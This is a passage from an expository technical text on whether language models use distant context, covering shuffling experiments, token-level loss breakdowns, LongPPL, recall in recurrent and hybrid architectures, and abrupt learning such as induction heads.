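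Transformers can take in far more text. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they use it. The researchers mainly studied the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that could read 8,192 tokens at once and had the best perplexity at the time on a benchmark of old books. They measured perplexity on 220,000 tokens from 49 books, with each token near the end of a long input. They then shuffled up to 6,000 of the earliest tokens in the input, or replaced them with a passage from another book. Overall perplexity barely changed as long as the nearest 2,000 tokens stayed intact, and shuffling the distant text lowered it slightly.

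Some tokens became harder to predict, which the average did not show. About a tenth of the scored tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, like the name of a character who returns after a long absence. Perplexity on these tokens rose to 172 when the researchers shuffled 6,000 tokens and to 174 when they replaced them. Tokens that complete a split word, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", also became harder to predict.

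In one book, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10 nats. If chapters were 5,000 tokens long, a 10-nat increase at every heading would raise the aggregate loss by only about 10/5,000, or 0.002 nats.

Sun and colleagues also found that the kind of book mattered, by giving the model more text rather than shuffling it. Overall perplexity stopped improving after 2,000 tokens of context, but perplexity on fiction and continuous narratives kept improving until about 5,000.

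These results don't show that the model was following the plot. Sun and colleagues also gave it a passage and six possible continuations, one real and five from elsewhere in the same book, and checked whether it gave the real one the highest probability. Extending the earlier text beyond 2,000 tokens didn't help. In another test, they pasted an exact copy of the upcoming words into the earlier text. The model predicted the words very well if the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but got no benefit from a copy more than 2,000 tokens back. This is strong evidence that it couldn't use the order of distant text, even when that order revealed the next words. The model is small and old by current standards, so the result describes Transformers at one stage in their history and doesn't measure how much long-range structure books contain.

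### Training on scrambled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words within every sentence in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles. They pretrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter network that learns to fill in masked words, on this text and then fine-tuned it on common language tasks with normal word order. Its average accuracy was only 3.3 points lower than that of a model pretrained on normal text. A model pretrained on words drawn at random from the whole collection was 18 points lower. Most of what these tasks required from pretraining was therefore knowledge of which words tend to occur together.

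But the model could have learned word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks. They also tested grammar without fine-tuning, by masking a verb and comparing the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. In sentences like "The letters in the drawer are old", where another noun comes between subject and verb, the normal model preferred the correct form 91% of the time and the model trained on shuffled text 59%, with 50% expected by chance. The two models scored almost the same on another of the three grammar tests, which used nonsensical sentences.

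Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose steadily with the amount of shuffling in pretraining. In this case the loss was more informative than the benchmarks, because it distinguished models whose accuracy after fine-tuning was nearly the same.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. Shuffling a short sentence also leaves some neighboring pairs intact by chance. Sentence length is another clue, because some words are more common in short sentences. A simple classifier given the shuffled model's internal activations could identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence with 72% accuracy, compared with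 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model that received no information about position.

Ravishankar and colleagues also found six tasks on which shuffled pretraining caused a larger drop in scores, averaging 8.1 points, even though the models were fine-tuned on normal text. Some of these tasks involve working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the topic equally well, so a reader needs the word order to know who explained the theory.

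These models were trained on text with its sentences in their normal order, so the results are only indirect evidence about long-range structure. Sinha and colleagues also trained a model on text with words shuffled across spans of up to 512 tokens. It was 77.6% accurate at judging whether one sentence implies another, compared with 82.6% for the model trained on words shuffled within each sentence. But the wider shuffle also mixes words from different sentences, so the drop can't be attributed to sentence order alone.

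### Shuffles that a reader could undo

Shuffling the training text changes both the words a model must predict and the context it predicts them from. A random shuffle makes the text less predictable, so even a perfect model would have a higher loss on it. A sentence of ten different tokens can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Picking one at random adds up to ln(10!) = 15.1 nats to the lowest achievable loss on the sentence, or 1.5 nats per token. The increase is smaller if the words could originally go in more than one order.

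A shuffle that follows a fixed rule doesn't raise this minimum. If every ten-token sentence is rearranged in the same way, anyone who knows the rule can restore the original. The scrambled sentence as a whole is therefore exactly as predictable as the original, and a perfect model would have the same total loss on both. Any extra loss must come from the model's difficulty in learning the scrambled text.

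Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues used both kinds of shuffle in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models, which predict the next token, on a dozen altered versions of the same English text. Perplexity was highest after random shuffling, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then fixed shuffles within windows of ten, five and three tokens. It was lowest on unaltered English throughout training. Kallini and colleagues suggest that these models learn most easily when the words that help predict each other are close together.

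The extra loss from the fixed shuffles shows that a model can fail to use structure that a text contains. Models may also fail to use long-range structure in ordinary text, so a better model might gain a lot from the order of distant paragraphs even if a small one gains little.

In another set of experiments, Kallini and colleagues changed only how verbs show singular and plural. They replaced the normal endings with a marker token, which came immediately after the verb in one version, four tokens later in another and four words later in a third. Perplexity was almost the same for all three. But loss on the markers themselves was consistently lowest when they came immediately after the verb and highest when they came four words later. The models had learned the three rules to different degrees, but the markers were too small a share of the text for this to show clearly in the average. The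 researchers could find the difference because they had designed the rules and knew which tokens depended on them.

### Windows stitched from different books

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. They cut the text into windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. A model can use only the text inside its window, so a longer window lets it learn from connections between more distant parts of the text. Models of the same size began with the same parameters and received the same data in the same number of updates.

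Longer windows improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Loss on separate test texts was lowest with windows of about 8,192 tokens, while accuracy on language-understanding tasks and multiple-choice questions peaked at about 2,048. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes.

The researchers then replaced the coherent windows with stitched ones, each made of shuffled 512-token chunks from different books with separators between them. They kept the window lengths, number of tokens and number of updates the same. With stitched windows, the loss stayed within 0.07 of its value at 512 tokens. Both the improvement and the later decline therefore required related text within the window, not just training on longer inputs.

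This control removed all relevant distant text as well as order, because a chunk from another book has different characters, a different subject and a different author. The researchers could have isolated the value of order by shuffling chunks from the same book. If the results had then matched those for coherent windows, the models would probably have been using distant text for its names and topics, much as Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM did. Uzunoglu and colleagues also ran the stitched control only on models with 20 million and 55 million parameters, and reported only their loss, so we can't be sure that the changes in accuracy have the same cause or that larger models would respond in the same way.

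The test texts were also short, averaging 28, 88 and 504 tokens in the three sets used to measure loss. The best training windows for these sets were 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens respectively. So the rise in loss with the longest windows means the models became worse at predicting short texts, but they may still have become better at using long ones. A developer who chose a window length by this loss could give up long-range ability without knowing it.

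### Learning to rely on the context

Uzunoglu and colleagues think that long windows do harm because a model that can find information in its context has less reason to store it in its parameters. They support this with a short proof. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that a model's parameters must hold to keep its error below some limit when it can read k tokens. If m is greater than k, then

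I(m) ≤ I(k)

because a model that can read m tokens can always ignore the extra ones and do what the other model did. The proof establishes that a model with more context can get by with less stored knowledge, but not that training will produce such a model.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Eight short background statements came before each question. All eight supported the correct answer for some models and were about a different subject for others. The researchers then tested every model on new questions with helpful statements, misleading statements or none. The table gives the average accuracy of the smallest and largest models, in percent.

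| Statements in the test | 0.6B, trained with irrelevant statements | 0.6B, trained with helpful statements | 14B, trained with irrelevant statements | 14B, trained with helpful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 47.7 | 73.8 | 86.3 | 89.8 |
| None | 28.6 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 58.4 |
| Misleading | 25.6 | 8.9 | 43.0 | 28.5 |

Training with helpful statements made the models better at using them, but worse without them and much easier to mislead. The three model sizes in between showed the same pattern, although the 8-billion-parameter model's drop without statements was only 1.7 points and wasn't statistically significant. The unfamiliar format doesn't explain the drop, because the models trained with helpful statements were still 3.7 to 7.5 points behind when the researchers put eight irrelevant statements before every test question.

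The researchers also fine-tuned only some parts of the smaller models. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers are often linked to stored knowledge. With misleading statements, models scored about 6 to 12 points lower when only their attention layers were trained than when only their feed-forward layers were. During pretraining, longer windows also shifted the pressure of training toward the attention layers.

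Helpful context doesn't always create this dependence. In another experiment, tiny models learned simple tasks from prompts containing worked examples. With more examples, the models came to depend on the examples for operations on letters and binary digits, but not for digit-by-digit arithmetic.

The statements before each exam question came to only about 200 tokens, so the fine-tuning result bears more on consistency across contexts than on long-range structure. A developer who tested these models only with helpful statements, as in training, would see an improvement and miss the new weakness.

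### Reasoning in the wrong order

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the steps in a reasoning model's chain of thought matters. They collected models' reasoning from ten attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems, scrambled it, and gave it back to the model that had written it. The model had to answer immediately so that it couldn't solve the problem afresh. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

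| Reasoning supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1-671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In original order | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the three models did about as well with all the words shuffled as with the words in their original order. Shuffling tokens severely hurt performance because it broke up words and numbers. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning was just as tolerant of shuffled lines and words on these problems, which suggests that the tolerance comes from pretraining.

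One reason is that the reasoning usually already contains the answer. In one published example, the correct answer, 70, appears seven times. When the researchers masked the answer wherever it occurred, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so the model could often work out the answer from the remaining steps in any order.

Line order became important when Chen and colleagues removed other clues. With the question deleted and every letter in the reasoning masked, GPT-OSS still got 92.8% right when the lines were in order, but only 54.0% when they were shuffled. The model can probably identify the final answer either from nearby words, such as "the answer is", or from its position near the end. Either clue is often enough, so shuffling the lines does little damage unless the words are also masked.

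Order also mattered more for code. Chen and colleagues say in their summary that shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point in every subject, but their results for code show drops of 2.5 to 9.6 points. Shuffling words lowered OLMo's score on code from 55.9% to 0.25%.

Disturbing the order during training gives different results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that fine-tuning on examples with shuffled or deleted reasoning steps made a model significantly less accurate. Fine-tuning on examples that reached the wrong answer lowered accuracy much less, by 3.2%. Learning to reason apparently depends more on how the steps in the examples follow from each other than on whether the conclusions are correct.

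These findings are compatible because the models did different tasks. Chen and colleagues' models only had to find an answer in reasoning that was already complete. A model writing its own reasoning has to produce each result before it can use it in the next step, and shuffled examples are presumably bad training for that. So a test in which a model reads finished text can make order look unimportant even if the model couldn't have written the text without it. Teacher forcing has the same limitation because the model predicts each token from existing text rather than from its own output.

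### What a small rise in loss can mean

If shuffling distant text hardly raises a model's average loss, there could be several reasons. The order may matter a great deal, but only for predicting a few tokens. The model may not use the order. Or the words may supply the same information as their order, so that shuffling them loses little. The average loss would be the same in each case, so choosing between these explanations requires a different experiment.

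Researchers can look for rare effects by separately scoring the tokens that should depend on the order, as Sun and colleagues did with distant names and Kallini and colleagues did with verb markers. If the loss rises sharply on those tokens, the model uses the order and the average has diluted the effect. If it doesn't, the other explanations remain possible.

A researcher can test whether a model can use distant order at all by writing text in which that order is certain to help. Sun and colleagues' pasted copy is a good example, because a model that used the distant sequence would have predicted the next words almost perfectly. Training comparisons can also show that distant text is useful. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that coherent windows longer than 512 tokens lowered the loss and stitched ones didn't, so their models must have learned something from the related text in the longer windows,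 though not necessarily from its order.

Redundancy is harder to detect. One approach is to remove the other clues and shuffle again, as Chen and colleagues did by masking the letters and deleting the question. Another is to test whether a classifier can recover the original order, as Ravishankar and colleagues did, although the classifier may find information that the model doesn't use. Reversible shuffles address a related problem by separating what a model fails to learn from what the shuffle destroyed.

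A large rise in loss can also be misleading if the model is unused to scrambled input. A researcher can check this by training the model further on text with scrambled context and normal targets. If the rise disappears, the model didn't need the lost order to predict that text.

These studies scored words in books, grammatical markers, exam answers and solutions to set problems, none of which establishes whether a model keeps pursuing a goal. Keeping a goal may not even depend on the order of distant text. An instruction such as "don't delete any files" is one short sentence, and a model could remember it for an entire task without using the order of anything else it had read. To test whether the instruction still has an effect, an experimenter would have to run the task with and without it and compare which files the model deletes.

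## Which tokens carry long-range dependence

Sun and colleagues found the effect of distant text because they knew to look at names that had last appeared thousands of tokens earlier. In most text nobody has marked the tokens that depend on distant material, so researchers need a rule for picking them out. They have tried several, which give different answers about how many such tokens there are and which models predict them best.

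### Splitting an average into groups

Suppose a rule sorts every token in a test set into one of several groups. If group g contains a share f(g) of the tokens and has a mean loss of L(g), the aggregate loss is

L = Σ f(g) × L(g)

The formula also gives the difference in loss between two models scored on the same tokens. Each group contributes its share of tokens times the difference between the two models' mean losses on that group.

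Take a text in which 5% of tokens depend on distant material and nearby words are enough to predict the rest. Two models might have these losses, in nats:

| Group | Share of tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tokens | 95% | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Long-range tokens | 5% | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| All tokens | 100% | 2.05 | 2.05 |

Model A gives the right token about 5% more probability than Model B in a typical local case, but Model B gives it 2.6 times as much as Model A in a typical long-range case. Their average losses are equal because there are 19 local tokens for every long-range one, so Model A's loss being 0.05 nats lower on local tokens offsets its being 0.95 nats higher on long-range tokens.

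Real models can differ in this way. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia articles. One used attention, so it could look back at every earlier token. Another used Mamba-2, a recurrent design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Mamba-2 had the better overall perplexity, 18.61 against 19.35. But on tokens that completed a rare pair already seen in the previous 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 20.02, against 3.92 for the attention model. Mamba-2's loss was therefore 0.04 nats lower on average but 1.63 nats higher on the tokens that required looking something up.

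### Tokens that repeat an earlier pairing

If an article mentions Tim Rice and the word "Tim" comes up again later, a model can predict "Rice" by remembering the earlier pairing. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) used this ability, called associative recall, to explain why some alternatives to attention that use less compute had higher losses. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The main alternatives were gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance, not on what the tokens are.

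Arora and colleagues counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context and had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can memorise. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in loss between gated convolutions and attention.

One pair of models shows how the calculation works. A gated convolution called Hyena had a loss of 2.45, compared with 2.40 for an attention model of similar size. On recall tokens the losses were 1.61 and 0.77. The recall tokens therefore contributed

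0.064 × (1.61 − 0.77) = 0.054 nats

which is the entire gap, allowing for rounding. On all other tokens Hyena was very slightly better. The share was lower for some designs, at 66% for one of the larger gated convolutions and about 40% for convolutions without gating.

Making the convolutional model bigger didn't solve the problem, since a 70-million-parameter attention model predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size. But adding an operation that responds to repeated pairs closed more than 80% of the gap on these tokens, even when fewer than a tenth of a convolutional model's layers had it. This is good evidence that the rule had identified a real weakness.

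Earlier researchers had missed this weakness because gated convolutions got perfect scores on artificial recall tests. Those tests had one query per input, always at the same position, and used a small vocabulary. Ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances. Breaking ordinary loss down by token revealed the weakness that those tests had missed.

Recurrent designs have improved since 2023, but *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) still describes recall as the ability where they most visibly trail attention. Some experiments suggest that recall in Mamba, one of these designs, depends on a small convolution inside each layer rather than on its main memory, but another study that tuned the learning rates disputes this.

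### What hybrid models add

Many recent models are hybrids, which alternate attention layers with layers that need less compute. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. The two models have closely matched tokenizers, training data and training recipes. Li and Merrill scored both models on the same tokens and subtracted one model's loss from the other's at each position.

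The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better than the Transformer did. In prose, its loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words, such as "of" and "the". On tokens that completed a repeated sequence, its advantage shrank as the sequence got longer and almost disappeared for the longest ones. Repetition explains very little of the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer, although it explained most of attention's advantage over convolutions in 2023.

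Li and Merrill wrote short texts in which the target token came 32 to 1,024 tokens after the information needed to predict it. Some texts introduced a man and a woman with different jobs and later required the pronoun for the person with one of those jobs. Others gave two characters different attributes and later asked which character had one of them. The hybrid model did better than the Transformer on both. The Transformer did better, at every distance, when the target was a bracket or tag that closed one opened earlier. All these tokens depend on earlier text, so distance alone doesn't determine which model predicts them better. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of a changing situation, such as who now has a book, but they say they don't know.

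Li and Merrill also compared three models with a billion parameters each: a Transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model. Late in training, the recurrent model and the Transformer had roughly the same aggregate loss. The recurrent model was better on content words that didn't complete a repeated sequence, but on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, it was worse than both others by 0.10 to 0.20 nats. Li and Merrill recommend reporting such filtered losses beside the aggregate. This takes almost no extra computation, because the software has already computed the loss on every token.

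### How LongPPL selects tokens

A rule based on exact repetition misses tokens that depend on distant text in other ways, and it includes many that a model could predict from the last few sentences. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead measured how much distant text helps a model predict each token. They wanted to explain why several studies had found no relation between perplexity and task performance for long texts, even though perplexity on short texts is a good predictor of performance on short tasks (*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, 2025).

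Their measure, LongPPL, uses two models. The first, called the evaluator, selects the tokens. It scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. The difference is the gain from distant text:

gain = ln p(token, given full context) − ln p(token, given short context)

Fang and colleagues keep a token if it meets two conditions:

gain > 2 and ln p(token, given full context) > −2

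The first condition requires distant text to multiply the token's probability by more than e², or about 7.4. The second requires the evaluator to give the token a probability of at least 13.5% with the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then.

For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.6 has a gain of ln 12, or 2.48, and passes both tests. One that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 has a gain of 1.50, so it fails the first. One that rises from 0.001 to 0.05 has a gain of 3.91 but fails the second, because ln 0.05 is −3.00.

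The model under test then scores the selected tokens, which Fang and colleagues call key tokens, with the full context. If there are n of them,

LongPPL = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln p(key token, given full context)]

LongPPL is perplexity averaged only over key tokens. The model that selects these tokens has to be good at using long texts. When Fang and colleagues let each model select its own key tokens, LongPPL could no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones, presumably because a weak model selects only the tokens it can already predict.

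The rule was tested on LongEval, where a model has to find a number in one line of a very long list and the answer tokens are known. The gain alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together with 98.2%.

Fang and colleagues then computed LongPPL for a range of models on 50 long government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with those scores, since lower perplexity should go with higher ones.

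| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by gain | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL, Qwen2-72B as evaluator | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, Llama-3.1-8B as evaluator | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

Weighting every token by its gain worked much less well than discarding most tokens, probably because the many tokens that gain nothing still count. The exact thresholds mattered less. Lowering the required gain from 2 to 1 weakened the correlation with RULER to −0.69, the worst result among the settings tested.

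Ordinary perplexity and LongPPL can rank models very differently. Of the nine models for which Fang and colleagues list figures, CLEX-7B had the second-best ordinary perplexity and, with Qwen2-72B as the evaluator, the worst LongPPL. Nine models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The models also came from different developers and used different tokenizers, which puts ordinary perplexity at a disadvantage.

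### LongPPL on more comparable models

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, removed that disadvantage. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, and varied only four details of the architecture. One was whether some layers could attend to only the most recent 4,096 tokens. They pretrained each model on 140 billion tokens, then trained it on another 10 billion tokens with longer inputs.

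Scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the long-input training accounted for only 6%. Perplexity on separate test texts was not much better. The most informative of 11 samples, from Wikipedia, accounted for 39%, while samples of code and academic writing accounted for 1% to 20%. LongPPL correlated closely with both HELMET and RULER. Differences between tokenizers can't explain the weak relationship between average loss and these scores.

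LongPPL can also reveal temporary differences between models. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard Transformer with six hybrids. Their ordinary validation loss curves almost coincided throughout training, but their LongPPL differed widely early on before converging. LongPPL improved most slowly for a hybrid in which half the layers could attend to only the last 2,048 tokens. The researchers argue that a window of this size supplies most of what a model needs to predict the next token, so the layers that can attend further are under less pressure to learn to use distant text. They call this effect "Large-Window Laziness".

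In the same study, removing positional information from the full-attention layers of another hybrid barely changed ordinary loss but substantially improved LongPPL. The RULER score rose from 46.1 to 52.9 in a model with 0.66 billion parameters.

In the same study, limiting the full-attention layers to about the previous 2,048 tokens raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the recurrent layers in the same way made little difference. Recurrent layers may help over shorter distances and contribute little over longer ones, which would reconcile this result with Li and Merrill's suggestion that recurrent layers keep track of a document. Li and Merrill used artificial texts to test distances of up to 1,024 tokens, whereas LongPPL selects tokens that need text from more than about 4,096 tokens back.

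Several of the same researchers later used LongPPL to monitor training on long inputs in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Key tokens made up just 1.42% of their test set, so if a model's loss on each of those tokens fell by one nat, its aggregate loss would fall by only 0.014. LongPPL still scaled as regularly as ordinary loss tends to. A formula fitted to smaller models predicted its logarithm for models more than three times as large with an average error below 2%. The researchers paired LongPPL with ShortPPL, the perplexity on tokens that the evaluator predicts slightly better without the distant text. A developer who tracks both can see whether a model improves on one kind of token while getting worse on the other.

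If key tokens matter as much as these correlations suggest, giving them more weight in training should improve a model's use of long texts. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that weighting all tokens equally may be one reason models struggle with long inputs. Fang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on books. They multiplied each token's loss by its probability given the full context divided by its probability given a short context, capping the multiplier at 5. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was often smaller. When the training text was scientific papers, the model scored 16% with weighting and 14% without.

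### How widely the gains are spread

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, found that distant text matters for many more tokens than the small minority these results suggest. They gave three models six long books, repeatedly doubled the context from 2,000 tokens to 64,000, and counted how many tokens became easier or harder to predict at each doubling. More than 40% of tokens became easier in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and doubling, and 39.8% did in the other. Hu and colleagues conclude that the fall in average loss comes from a large number of tokens.

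But nearly as many tokens became harder to predict. Doubling the context of one model, Yi, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens improved predictions for 39.8% of tokens and worsened them for 35.4%. Across all 15 combinations, the share that improved was only about 3 to 10 percentage points larger than the share that got worse. Any change to a model's input slightly shifts most of its probabilities, so many of these changes may not reflect useful information in the added text. Counting tokens also treats a gain of 0.001 nats the same as a gain of 5 nats.

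A rough calculation suggests that a very small group of tokens could supply half or more of the benefit of longer context, while small gains spread over many tokens supply much of the rest. In the later study by Qiao and colleagues, 1.42% of tokens gained at least 2 nats each from text beyond the nearest 4,000 tokens or so. These gains alone would lower the average loss by at least 0.0142 × 2, or 0.028 nats. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, extending Yi's context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its average loss by 0.054. The comparison is crude because the two studies used different models and different kinds of text. LongPPL would miss the small gains, so it can't replace the aggregate loss.

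Hu and colleagues also found that nouns and adjectives benefited most from the added text, and that the first piece of a word usually benefited more than the later pieces. Tokens tended to benefit more when the added text contained extra copies of the five-token sequence they completed, which fits the earlier findings about recall.

Some of the improvement may come from greater confidence rather than from the content of the distant text. With longer inputs, the models became more confident in their top guess, whether it was right or wrong. If a model was underconfident with shorter inputs, this change would lower its loss on many tokens even if it used no information from the added text.

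### When ordinary perplexity predicts better

Ordinary perplexity clearly beat LongPPL in a study of mathematical reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prepared 14 versions of a training set of school mathematics problems, each presenting the solutions differently, for example as bare answers, short explanations or computer programs. They measured how predictable each version was to Gemma-3 4B, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each version and compared the copies' accuracy.

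Training texts with lower ordinary perplexity tended to produce more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlations for LongPPL were only 0.60 and 0.62. Intrinsic dimension, the measure Prasad and colleagues proposed, did better than either. They attribute LongPPL's weak result to the short solutions, which averaged between 9 and 879 tokens. LongPPL's usual short context of 4,096 tokens would normally contain the entire problem and solution. The study also used perplexity to compare training texts for one model, not to compare models on one text. Its findings therefore limit where LongPPL is useful but don't undermine the results on long documents.

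Even in this study, ordinary perplexity did not fully capture how the parts of a text fit together. Three versions of the training set had irrelevant steps from other problems inserted into short solutions.

| Training solutions | Perplexity before fine-tuning | Overall accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 2.73 | 32.6 |
| With 2 irrelevant steps | 3.43 | 26.3 |
| With 4 irrelevant steps | 3.12 | 21.4 |
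| With 8 irrelevant steps | 2.86 | 11.7 |

Among the versions with irrelevant steps, perplexity fell as accuracy got worse. The problem was how the steps related to one another. Each inserted step was presumably easy enough to predict on its own, so adding more steps raised the share of easy tokens in the average.

### Tokens that decide a plan

All these rules select tokens by a property specified in advance, such as repetition, part of speech or gain from distant text. A token that decides a plan may have none of these properties. In the earlier route-finding example, suppose the text described the map a few hundred tokens back, with four roads leaving the starting point. The most important token is the name of the first road to take. That name has already appeared in the description, but so have the other three, so a model can't choose the right one by recall alone. LongPPL leaves the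 token out because the map is well within the nearest 4,096 tokens and text from further back adds nothing.

LongPPL may still exclude the token that names the right road when the map is 10,000 tokens back. Suppose the roads are always called north, south, east and west. An evaluator that can't work out the route gives the right road a probability of about 25% with or without the map in its context. The gain from the map is close to zero, so LongPPL excludes the token, even if the model under test can find the route perfectly. Key tokens are by definition tokens that the evaluator can predict from distant text, so LongPPL is poorly suited to detecting an ability that the evaluator lacks. This is a serious limitation for monitoring the most capable models.

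Sorting tokens by the size of their loss doesn't identify decisions either. A model that guesses among four roads has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, on the first turn. It has the same loss when four synonyms are equally likely and nothing later depends on the choice. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) proposes reporting the median and other percentiles of the loss, because a few tokens with very high losses can dominate the mean. In one of its experiments, a change made the mean loss worse but improved the quality of generated text, as judged by a language model. Percentiles don't require a theory about which tokens matter, but for the same reason they can't distinguish a decision from a choice of wording.

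Deciding tokens can be common words. The first word of a reply, such as "Sure" or "Sorry", may determine whether a model helps with a request. An experimenter who writes the text can know in advance which token decides the outcome, as with the first turn on a map. In ordinary text, the most direct test is to change the token, let the model continue from each alternative, and see whether the outcomes differ.

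## Abrupt learning beneath a smooth loss curve

Splitting the loss by kind of token shows which kinds a model predicts badly at one point in training. Researchers can also save copies of the model throughout training, called checkpoints, and compare the loss on the same tokens across them. The average loss usually falls smoothly, but the loss on a single token often stays high for a long time, then drops sharply (a learning event) and levels off.

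### How sharp drops add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a test set is divided into 100 groups, each containing 1% of the tokens. Every group starts with a loss of 3 nats. When the model learns the pattern a group depends on, that group's loss falls to 1 nat within 50 steps, which lowers the aggregate loss by 0.01 × 2, or 0.02 nats. The model learns the common patterns early and the rarer ones later.

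| Training steps | Groups learned | Aggregate loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 40 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 | 1.80 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 10 | 1.60 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 5 | 1.50 |

The aggregate loss falls quickly and then flattens, like an ordinary loss curve, although no group improved gradually. Magnifying the last 1,000 steps could still reveal five drops of 0.02 nats each. With 10,000 groups instead of 100, each drop would be 0.0002 nats, which is too small to see.

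The average loss could follow the same path if every token improved gradually, so a smooth curve isn't evidence for either account. A sudden drop shows up in the average only when many tokens improve together. If loss on 20 of the groups fell in the same 50 steps, the average would drop by 0.4 nats in that window.

### Drops large enough to see

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known visible drop in loss. Each attention layer in a Transformer contains several units called heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This lets a model perform associative recall, as in the earlier "Tim Rice" example.

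Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training. They measured how much a model gains from context with an in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative if the model predicts the later token better. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a small bump in the curve.

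One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form these heads, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and for some of them the researchers had just 15 checkpoints.

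Even this improvement made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

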